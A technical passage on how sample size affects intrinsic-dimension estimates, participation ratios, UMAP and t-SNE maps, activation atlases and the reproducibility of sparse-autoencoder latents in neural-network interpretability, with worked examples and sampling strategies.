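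For the last hidden layer, the researchers used about 2,000 images from all the categories. The estimated dimension ranged from about 12 to 25, although these layers had 512 to 4,096 neurons. Networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer errors on new images (the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94). In one network with random weights, the estimates hardly changed from layer to layer, so the rise and fall across the layers of trained networks seems to come from training.

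The global dimension was much higher. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 directions accounted for 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave about 18. To check whether estimation error could explain the difference, Ansuini and colleagues generated artificial data with the same variances and correlations but no curvature. On these data, TwoNN gave a value about a hundred times as large as on the real activations. This is good evidence that the activations lie on a curved surface.

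Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, used a different method and obtained similar figures of 16 dimensions for a face-recognition network and 19 for a ResNet, each with 512 neurons in the layer studied. They also trained a network to compress the ResNet's activation vectors to 19 numbers. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell only from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 numbers preserved most of the information needed for classification.

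If these figures are roughly right, increasing a sample from 100,000 to a million would shorten neighbour distances by about 9% to 17% in the last hidden layer, but only about 2% at the peak. Ansuini and colleagues warn that TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, and they treat such values as lower bounds, so the true improvement could be even smaller.

### Whether the estimates track the true dimension

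The true dimension of the data can't increase as the data pass through a network. In the two-pixel layer, two brightness values determine all three activations, so the activations have at most two dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove this for any network whose layers are Lipschitz, meaning that each layer magnifies distances by at most a fixed factor, and argue that nearly all common networks qualify. Estimates of the dimension nevertheless increase from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that TwoNN and similar methods don't measure the true dimension of a network's activations, even for comparisons between layers.

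They found the same contradiction in language models. They ran 10,000 prompts based on Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and recorded the activation vector of each prompt's last token. The Gride estimates rose in the early layers of all three models and later fell.

Schulte and Rügamer attribute the rise in estimated dimension to neighbour distances growing by similar amounts. For example, if distances of 1 and 2 both grow by 10, they become 11 and 12, and their ratio falls from 2 to 1.09. TwoNN gives a higher dimension when this ratio is closer to 1. The estimates also rose and fell with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread across directions, and the researchers suggest interpreting them as a reflection of that spread instead.

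Stretching can have a similar effect. If 1,000 points were scattered over a strip 100 long and 0.01 wide, neighbouring points would be about 0.1 apart, ten times the strip's width. The strip would look like a line, and TwoNN would give about 1. If the next layer made the strip 10,000 times as wide, the points would fill a square and the estimate would be about 2. The true dimension would be 2 in both cases. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes a similar example and attributes the apparent rise in dimension with depth to estimating it from a finite set of points.

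Strictly speaking, the dimension of a language model's activations is zero. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of a given length, and isolated points have dimension zero. The activations are still hard to cover, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

These are strong objections to treating the estimates as properties of a network, but they matter less for choosing a sample size, because coverage is measured at a particular resolution and the true dimension describes a set at infinitely small distances. At a resolution of 0.1, about 1,000 points are enough to cover the narrow strip, as they would be for a line. An estimate of 1 is therefore more useful at this resolution than the true value of 2, but it cannot be used to predict how many samples a much finer resolution would need.

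### The participation ratio

The most common measures of global dimension use the variance of the activations along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The first direction is the one with the greatest variance, the second has the greatest variance of those perpendicular to the first, and so on. If the variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

If 200 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 200. Directions with little variance count for less. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that when the ratio is N, the N strongest directions typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

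A single dominant direction can bring the participation ratio close to 1 even when the activations vary along many others. Suppose one direction has 99.9% of the variance and 200 others share the remaining 0.1% equally. The participation ratio is about 1/0.999², or 1.002. Removing the dominant direction would raise it to 200. This can easily happen in language models, which often have a few neurons with enormous activations. Researchers should therefore report the variances of the strongest directions alongside any participation ratio.

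The ratio also depends on the number of inputs. Subtracting the average activation vector leaves P inputs with at most P − 1 directions of variation, so 50 inputs cannot give a ratio above 49. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli* (2016) reports higher dimensions for a VGG network on the larger of two datasets and attributes the difference mainly to the number of images. That study used a different variance-based measure.

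### Correcting for the number of inputs

Chun and colleagues worked out how far the usual calculation, which they call naive, falls short. If a researcher samples P inputs and records Q neurons from a larger population, then on average

1/naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

The approximation assumes that P, Q and the true ratio are large and that the activations are centred around zero. It also assumes that all inputs produce activation vectors of about the same length, and that all neurons have about the same overall strength of response. If all neurons are recorded, as is usually possible for an artificial network, the 1/Q term disappears. A layer with a true ratio of 200 would then give these results:

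| Inputs | Naive participation ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 196 |

If some inputs produce much longer vectors than others, the 1/P term becomes 1/(Pψ), where ψ is roughly the fraction of inputs that produce a strong response. If ψ is 0.1, 1,000 inputs are as informative as 100, and the naive ratio is about 67 instead of 167.

The error occurs because the calculation compares each input with itself. Suppose the activation vectors xᵢ are centred and have length 1. The participation ratio is then 1 divided by the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs of inputs. If the true ratio is 200, this square averages 1/200 for two different inputs, but it is always 1 for an input paired with itself. Among 100 inputs, 1% of the pairs match an input with itself, so the average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/200, or about 0.015, and the naive ratio is about 67. In an unlimited population,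 the chance of picking the same input twice would be zero, so this error would not occur.

The correction averages only over pairs of different inputs. In the example, this gives 1/200 and therefore the right answer. Subtracting the average activation introduces products that involve up to four inputs, and the corrected method requires all four to be different. If the researcher has recorded only some of the neurons, the method applies the same correction to them. A small error remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased.

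Chun and colleagues tested the correction on a Llama 3 base model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and the 4,096 activations for each sentence's last token. They calculated the ratio for random subsets of the sentences in each language and averaged over the languages. In the last layer, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as the number of sentences changed, while the naive estimate varied strongly. With only a tenth of the sentences, the naive ratio was much too low in every layer, but it still rose and fell across the layers in broadly the same way.

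This test shows that the correction makes estimates from small and large subsets agree. It does not show that 483 sentences represent the language. The model's true ratio is unknown, but in simulations with a known dimension of 50, the corrected estimates were close to the true value over a wide range of sample sizes.

The same correction can estimate local dimension when applied only to points within a small distance of a chosen point. In a simulation with added noise, this local estimate approached the true local dimension as the distance shrank, while TwoNN's estimate was much too high.

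### Plotting distance and dimension against sample size

These methods suggest a practical test for a probe dataset:

1. Set aside a random group of photographs or documents, and record activation vectors from them. Splitting by photograph or document keeps near-duplicates from appearing on both sides.
2. Draw random samples of increasing size from the remaining data, such as 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million vectors.
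3. For each sample, find the distance from every held-out vector to its nearest sampled vector. Plot the median and the 99th percentile against the sample size, with logarithmic scales on both axes.
4. On the same horizontal axis, plot the corrected participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate.
5. Decide what distance is small enough, and count the held-out vectors that are farther than that from every sampled vector.

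The slope of the distance curve is about −1/d, so it gives another estimate of the dimension at that scale. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimated dimension from the slope of a similar curve. Suppose the median distance falls from 5.00 with 100,000 samples to 4.46 with a million. Then d is about ln 10/ln(5.00/4.46), or 20, and halving the distance from 4.46 would take about a trillion samples. Accepting the current resolution or narrowing the target would then make more sense than collecting more data.

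The distance in step 5 should depend on what the picture is for. It could be the typical distance between two activations that a researcher would describe in the same way, or the largest change to an activation vector that barely affects the network's output. The share of held-out vectors beyond the chosen distance then estimates the probability that a new activation is not covered, which is similar to the missing mass for kinds. If none of 10,000 held-out vectors is too far away, that probability is likely below about 0.03%. The median distance can't be used to estimate this probability, because a cluster that accounts for one activation in 10,000 has almost no effect on the median.

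A stable dimension estimate does not show that a sample spans the manifold. In Facco and colleagues' test, 2,500 points gave an almost perfect estimate for a 14-dimensional cube. But cutting each of the cube's axes in half creates 16,384 pieces, so at least 84% of them contained no points. The estimate can still be accurate because it requires only a typical selection of neighbourhoods, not samples from all of them. The corrected participation ratio can likewise be accurate for a sample that misses most of the manifold.

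These curves also can't show what the source of the data lacks. If every patch in the two-pixel example is brighter on the left, half of the sheet is missing, but the local dimension is still 2 and the held-out distances still shrink steadily as the sample grows. Chun and colleagues describe a way to reweight inputs that appear too often or too rarely, but it only works if the sampled distribution includes every kind of input in the intended one.

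A researcher can detect a gap in the probe dataset's coverage by using held-out vectors from a different source. In the example with land animals and boats, the clusters have a radius of 1 and their centres are 10 apart. If the probe dataset contains only land animals, the distance from a boat vector to its nearest sampled neighbour is at least 8, however many land-animal photographs the researcher adds.

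## What larger samples change in maps and learned dictionaries

Collecting more activations usually improves coverage, but it can also change a visualisation for reasons unrelated to coverage. A two-dimensional map depends on each vector's nearest neighbours, which get closer as the sample grows. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on more activations may learn different latents even when its reconstructions barely improve.

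### Neighbourhoods that shrink as the sample grows

t-SNE and UMAP use a roughly fixed number of neighbours for each vector. With 20 neighbours, UMAP links each vector to 2% of a sample of 1,000 but only 0.002% of a sample of a million. The same setting therefore covers a much smaller part of the distribution in the larger sample.

This makes the broad layout harder to get right. Suppose the activations lie evenly along a line and UMAP links each one to its ten nearest neighbours on each side. The two ends are then about 100 links apart with 1,000 activations and 100,000 links apart with a million. Only linked dots attract each other, so in the larger map the two ends have almost no influence on each other's positions. If the algorithm takes no more steps than before, it may leave the line folded or broken, and the arrangement of distant groups will depend more on where the dots started.

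A larger sample can help rare clusters separate. In the example where 1 photograph in 10,000 shows a boat, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten boat vectors. If each vector links to its 20 nearest neighbours, a boat vector links mostly to land animals, which pull it towards them. A sample of a million contains about 100 boat vectors, so all 20 of a boat vector's nearest neighbours can be other boats, and the cluster can form an island.

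A cluster needs more than k members to form a separate island in a map built with k neighbours. If a fraction p of activations belong to the cluster, the sample must contain at least about k/p activations. For the boats, a sample of 200,000 would contain k members on average, and a sample of about 290,000 would have a 95% chance of containing more than k. A million activations may therefore show islands that 100,000 could not, even if both samples include members of the rare cluster.

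One way to keep the broad layout stable is to set the number of neighbours to a fixed share of the sample, such as 1%. But boats make up only 0.01% of the photographs, so most of the neighbours of any boat would be photographs of other things, however large the sample. Two maps are probably best, one with a small fixed number of neighbours to show rare clusters and one with a fixed share of the sample to show the overall arrangement.

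A larger sample doesn't remove chance clumps either. Whatever the sample size, a region that should contain 20 activations typically has four or five too many or too few, or about 22%. That region is smaller in a larger sample, so the clumps become smaller and more numerous. Using 500 neighbours instead of 20 would reduce the variation to about 4%.

### Grid cells and maps of single classes

The icons in an activation atlas also depend on how many vectors each grid cell receives. If the vectors in a cell are typically a distance of 1 from their true average, the average of m random vectors from it is off by about 1/√m.

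| Activations | Typical error on a 20-by-20 grid | Typical error on a 320-by-320 grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 0.3 |

On the coarse grid, both errors are small compared with the spread within a cell, and the icons would probably look much the same. On the fine grid, the smaller sample's error is as large as that spread. The remark that 100,000 activations are "often sufficient" may therefore hold only for coarse atlases. If the error is to stay constant, the number of cells along each side can grow only as the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many activations allow ten times as many cells per side.

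In practice, cells hold unequal numbers of activation vectors. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* optionally sizes each cell by the number of vectors it averages, which helps readers spot icons based on only a few.

Atlases of single classes use much less data. One version keeps only the activations that support a chosen class more than any other. With a million activations and 1,000 classes, that leaves an average of 1,000 per class. The researchers generally got better results with t-SNE than with UMAP for these atlases, and suspect the sparser data is the reason. The same number of neighbours makes up a thousand times as large a share of such a sample as of the full one, so what works for the full atlas may not work for a single class.

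In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) used 300,000 activations from InceptionV1, taking one random position from each of 300 images per class. They found clusters in the original activation space, which avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional layout. Their method sorts the vectors by length into 70 overlapping ranges, clusters each range separately, and links any two clusters that share vectors. For comparison, they also drew t-SNE maps with a perplexity of 50 and UMAP maps with 20 neighbours.

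The result is a graph with branches and loops. In one layer, a cluster of 381 vectors split into a branch of animal legs and a branch of faces. The vectors from these branches were scattered all over the t-SNE and UMAP maps.

This method is also sensitive to sample size. Its clustering algorithm builds clusters around vectors that have at least five vectors within a distance ε, and treats isolated vectors as outliers. If ε stays the same and the sample grows tenfold, regions a tenth as dense can form clusters, and vectors in between may connect clusters that were separate. Rathore and colleagues used both a fixed ε and one chosen from the distances to each vector's fifth-nearest neighbour. The second adapts to the sample but has the same drawback as a fixed number of neighbours, because those distances shrink as the sample grows.

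### Repeating a map on independent samples

The simplest way to find out whether a cluster is an accident of sampling is to draw another sample and see whether it comes back. Positions on the two maps aren't comparable, so the comparison has to use the original vectors:

1. Divide the photographs or documents at random into three groups. Draw samples of equal size from two of them and keep the third for testing.
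2. Map both samples with the same settings, and mark the clusters on each map.
3. For each test vector, find the nearest sampled vector in activation space and copy its cluster label. Do this once for each map.
4. For each cluster on one map, find the cluster on the other that shares the most test vectors with it. Divide the number of test vectors in both clusters by the number in either.
5. Map one of the samples again from a different random start, to see how much of the disagreement comes from the layout alone.

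If one cluster receives 500 test vectors, its best match receives 520, and they share 450, the overlap is 450/570, or 0.79. The samples need to be separate because two random 90% samples of the same data share about 90% of their vectors, so their maps would agree on many accidental details.

A cluster that reappears in several independent samples is very unlikely to be a sampling accident, though it may still be peculiar to the dataset. A cluster that fails to reappear is harder to interpret, because it may be real but have too few examples in the new sample. If the boats formed a separate group on one map but the next sample contained only 15 of them, they would merge with the land animals.

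Rathore and colleagues compared their leg and face branches with about 86,000 nearby vectors and found that the branches were distinct from them. Those vectors came from the same sample of 300,000, so the check does not show that the branches would appear in another sample. ImageNet has around 1,000 training images per class, enough for three separate samples of that size.

### From 5 million to 500 million activations

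More data affects a dictionary differently, because the SAE learns its weights from the activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tested how much data training needs by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. The activations came from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B processing text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

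The study included four types of SAE. The standard type, ReLU, penalises the total activation of the latents. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of latents active per token, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, each trained to reconstruct the activations.

The researchers measured reconstruction by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's copies and checking how well the model still predicted text. A score of 1 means no loss of accuracy, and 0 means the copies were no better than setting the activations to zero. One BatchTopK SAE for Gemma scored 0.979 with 5 million activations, 0.985 with 50 million and 0.987 with 500 million. These scores are close, but the remaining loss is about 60% larger at 5 million than at 500 million (0.021 compared with 0.013).

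Most other scores rose and fell irregularly with the amount of data. Some of this is probably noise, since the published tables give one run for each setting, so averages over similar settings are more informative. In one test, a language model described latents from examples and then used the descriptions to predict when the latents would be active on new text. For Gemma, SAEs trained on 500 million activations scored higher than those trained on 5 million, by 0.02 for the ReLU type and 0.03 for BatchTopK. SAEs trained on 50 million scored nearly the same as those trained on 500 million.

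Feature absorption got worse with more data. This is when a general latent, such as one for words that start with L, sometimes fails to activate on a word like "lion" because a more specific latent activates instead. On a scale where 1 means no absorption, the ReLU SAEs for Gemma scored an average of 0.098 lower with 500 million activations than with 5 million. The smaller sample may not have been enough for the SAEs to learn as many specific latents.

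Individual latents changed much more than the scores. The researchers paired each latent in a smaller run with one in the 500-million run to maximise total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once with the decoder directions, which the SAE adds up to rebuild the activation. A latent counted as matched only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

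| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

A dictionary trained on 50 million activations can be nearly as good as the reference at reconstruction, even though fewer than half of its latents closely match the reference's. Training on the smaller sample could save most of the computation if the SAE is used only to reconstruct activations, but someone browsing the dictionary would see noticeably different latents.

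Without the similarity threshold, agreement was much higher. For the Gemma BatchTopK SAE, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents at 5 million activations and 83% at 50 million. But partners may have little in common. One pair consisted of a latent for medical topics, particularly cancer, and a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

The published examples also suggest that the runs started from the same random weights. Of the three pairs of latents listed with their positions in the two dictionaries, two have identical positions, such as number 1507 in both. With different starting weights, each of these matches would have had a chance of about 1 in 16,000 or less. One of the two pairs had a similarity below 0.2, so its matching position may come from the starting weights rather than from something both runs learned. Runs with different starting weights would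 probably have matched less well.

Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs. All of its SAEs started from the same random seed, which probably helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers.

The table also has no figure for two runs that both used 500 million activations but started from different weights. The 29% match at 50 million would be close to the best possible result if such runs matched on only 35% of their latents, but poor if they matched on 90%.

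### Whether training steps were held constant

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, and that only the share of activations retained changed between runs, while the number of training steps stayed fixed. These statements are hard to reconcile because, at that batch size, one pass through 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps and one pass through 5 million takes about 2,400.

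An SAE trained for a hundredth as many steps might differ from the reference even if 5 million activations were enough data, so the results could reflect too little training as well as too little data.

The sparsity of the SAEs suggests that either the small runs lasted for more than 2,400 steps or the researchers shortened the gradual increase in the penalty on active latents. That increase was supposed to take 5,000 steps. A run of 2,400 steps would have ended with about half of the intended penalty, and in this study halving the penalty roughly tripled the number of active latents. Yet the Gemma SAE with the strongest penalty averaged 83 active latents per token at 5 million activations and 84 at 500 million. If all runs had 244,000 steps and used each activation once, each batch in the smallest run would have contained only about 20 activations.

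A better test would compare 244,000 steps on 500 million different activations with 244,000 steps that reuse the same 5 million, at the same batch size. Any difference would then come from the variety of the data.

### When two dictionaries should agree

The study also includes a theorem about when an SAE trained on a random fraction q of the activations should learn the same latents as one trained on all of them. It makes four assumptions:

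- Both runs use the same kind of SAE, the same preprocessing and the same loss, averaged over the same distribution.
- As the number of activations grows, the average loss on each sample approaches the average loss over the whole distribution, for every possible setting of the weights.
- Training gets closer and closer to the lowest loss that its sample allows.
- Only one set of latents achieves the lowest loss over the whole distribution, apart from the order in which the SAE lists them, and clearly different sets do worse.

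If D₁ is the table of decoder directions learned from all N activations and D_q is the table learned from the fraction q, then the difference

min over P of ‖D_q − D₁P‖

approaches zero as N grows. Here P reorders the latents, so the formula measures the difference after finding the best order. The same is true for the encoder weights.

The proof is straightforward, because the second and third assumptions bring both runs close to the lowest loss, and the fourth allows only one dictionary near that loss. It doesn't establish how many activations are enough. The fraction q stays fixed while N grows, so even a 1% sample grows without limit.

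By the same reasoning, two runs that start from different random weights should learn the same latents if they have enough data. If they still differ, either training gets stuck before it reaches the lowest loss or more than one dictionary achieves that loss. More data alone wouldn't solve either problem.

### Differences between runs on the same data

Differences in the data can't explain the low sharing rate that Paulo and Belrose found. In their main experiment, they trained every SAE on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, and varied only the starting weights. This was 16 times as many tokens as in the reference runs above. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of them. The 30% figure comes from a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

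They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these latents had weak explanations, but some were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A person reading a single dictionary would therefore miss some interpretable features that another run would find.

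Longer training increased the overlap, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping too early. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, as did SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once. Latents that were active most often tended to appear in every run, while the rarest tended to appear in only one. A shortage of examples would produce this pattern, but the relationship was not consistent over the whole range of frequencies.

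Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more precisely by training 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a matching latent, meaning one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most latents had a match in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none.

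The researchers called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. On average, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. A latent active on 0.18% of tokens would have about 9,000 examples in 5 million tokens. Some unstable latents may be much rarer than average, but a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain most of the instability.

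Their explanation is that the SAEs describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose some activations are spread evenly over a plane. One SAE could represent every point using three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, at most two of them active at once. Another could use 60°, 180° and 300°. Both would be perfectly accurate, but the best match for any direction in the other set would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would count as shared. Collecting more points from the plane wouldn't make either set better than the other.

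The measurements fit this explanation. The unstable latents spanned fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 60–65% of the layer's total compared with 80%. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents in other runs well. However, 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is about 460, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size. Some of the agreement between runs would therefore occur by chance.

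Unstable latents also seem to matter less. Removing them affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. Descriptions of unstable latents were more often about the surface of the text, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

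Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of the usual size from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. To get a dictionary that another researcher could reproduce, training several SAEs on the same sample may therefore be more useful than training one on a larger sample.

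### Removing one dominant direction

The latents that seem most important can be among the least reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened a language model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

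They trace this to the dominant direction created by a few neurons' enormous activations. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE could represent it with a single latent, but it can also combine several latents that point partly along it and partly in other directions.

For example, two latents at 45° on either side of the direction would add up to a vector along it, because their sideways parts cancel. Removing one would leave the other's sideways part uncancelled and damage the reconstruction, so each would seem very important. Another run could get the same result from a completely different pair.

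Penalising the total activation of an SAE's latents favours one solution over others, whereas limiting only the number of active latents does little to do so. To produce a vector of length 1, a single aligned latent needs an activation of 1, while the two latents at 45° need about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the sharing rate among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. This may be one reason Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs, which already have the penalty.

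Delisle and Tan's main solution subtracts the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the finished reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the sharing rate among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The SAEs used the same 5 million activations as before, so a shortage of data had not caused this part of the problem. For an existing SAE, it worked about as well to leave out of the ranking any latents that point partly along the dominant direction (77.5–96%).

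The correction didn't make the whole dictionary reproducible. The sharing rate across all latents stayed between 44% and 68%. The latents responsible for the problem made up only about 1% of each dictionary. This may be why Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents generally matter little, although a few dozen can dominate a ranking.

A dominant direction can also inflate reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A researcher who increased the sample until the overall score stopped improving might stop long before the SAE had learned the other directions. This probably matters less for *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which removed extremely long activation vectors before training and measured the effect on predictions. The dominant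 direction also had little effect on the ranking for Gemma 2 2B, so it is unlikely to explain why only 2% of latents matched for that model.

Delisle and Tan's 5 million activations gave sharing rates of 44–68% between different random starts, while the same number gave matches of only 1–28% in the table above. The comparison isn't exact, because Delisle and Tan compared only decoder directions and most of their dictionaries were smaller. But they also used each activation about 16 times, training for 20,000 steps with 4,096 activations each. Reusing a small sample might therefore recover some of the reproducibility that otherwise seems to require more data.

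Training on more activations makes learned dictionaries more alike, but some of this effect may come from the additional training steps. Even with billions of tokens, many latents differ between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that start from different weights, probably because several dictionaries fit the activations about equally well. Training at least two SAEs from different starting weights at each sample size would show how much they still differ when data is plentiful.

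### Choosing which activations to keep

Researchers can also change which activations they collect without changing how many. A random sample keeps every kind of activation at its natural frequency, so rare kinds remain rare. For a stratified sample, researchers divide the inputs into known categories and take a chosen number from each.

*TopoAct* used stratified sampling, taking 300 images from each class. This made little difference because ImageNet's classes are already about the same size, and a random sample of 300,000 images would typically have included between 285 and 315 per class. Stratifying by class also doesn't improve coverage of things that have no class of their own, such as most people in the photographs. It is more useful when known categories differ greatly in size. If fiction makes up 1% of a corpus, taking equal amounts from ten sources, one of which is fiction, would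 give ten times as much fiction as a random sample of the same total size.

Farthest-point sampling needs no categories. It starts with one activation vector, then repeatedly adds the vector that is farthest from its nearest chosen vector. The coverage distance, which is the largest distance from any vector to its nearest chosen one, is never more than twice the best possible for the same number of points. To see why, suppose the coverage distance is r after m vectors have been chosen. Those m vectors and the farthest remaining one are then all at least r apart. If another set of m points had a coverage distance below r/2, at least one of its points would be within that distance of two of these m + 1 vectors, so those two would be less than r apart, which is a contradiction.

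If farthest-point sampling starts with a land animal from a collection that includes boats, the second vector it chooses will be a boat, because the clusters are far apart. A random sample would need about 30,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including a boat. But farthest-point sampling has to search the whole collection, and it is just as likely to pick a corrupted image or another outlier.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared farthest-point sampling with random sampling at each budget. Farthest-point sampling gave better automated descriptions in 79% of comparisons but consistently worse reconstruction for Gemma. The ReLU SAEs' average reconstruction score was 0.020 lower than with random sampling at 5 million activations and 0.007 lower at 50 million. The method favoured long activation vectors. The average vector length in its smallest Gemma sample was 29%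 above normal, while the random samples had the normal average.

The descriptions may be better simply because the SAEs trained on farthest-point samples were sparser. They used fewer latents per token on ordinary text, with an average of 51 for one BatchTopK SAE, compared with 80 after random sampling. Sparser SAEs tend to have latents that are easier to describe, but they also tend to reconstruct activations less accurately. Among the smaller ReLU SAEs for Gemma trained on 5 million random activations, the description score rose from 0.70 to 0.83 as the average number of active latents fell from 1,400 to 83, while the reconstruction score fell from 0.993 to 0.956. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would show whether a more varied sample has any benefit of its own.

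Geometric sketching, a method from single-cell biology, is a compromise between random and farthest-point sampling. It divides the data into boxes of equal size and samples evenly from the boxes that contain any data. An isolated vector therefore has the same chance of selection as a whole crowded box, whereas farthest-point sampling would probably choose it early. Box size matters a great deal, because if each occupied box contains only one activation, the method is the same as random sampling. This can easily happen when the intrinsic dimension is high.

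The table compares the four methods for a collection of a million photographs, 100 of which show boats. It assumes that the land animals occupy 40 boxes and the boats occupy 10.

| Method | Boats among 100 chosen photographs | What the method requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.01 on average | Nothing further |
| Stratified, half from each kind | 50 | Labels for boats and land animals |
| Farthest-point | At least 1 | Distances across the whole collection |
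| Geometric sketching | About 20 | A suitable box size |

All the samples except the random one distort frequencies, but a researcher who knows the true proportions can correct for this. In the stratified sample, boats make up 50% of the photographs instead of their true 0.01%, so each boat photograph should have a weight of 0.0002 when estimating how common something is. For the other methods, a researcher can assign every vector in the collection to the nearest sampled vector and use the number assigned to each as its approximate weight.

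For a map, it may be better to leave the rare kinds over-represented. With 20 neighbours, a random sample needs about 290,000 photographs to give boats a good chance of forming their own island. A sample of 10,000 that includes all 100 boats could show the same island, although someone would still have to search the full collection to find the boats.
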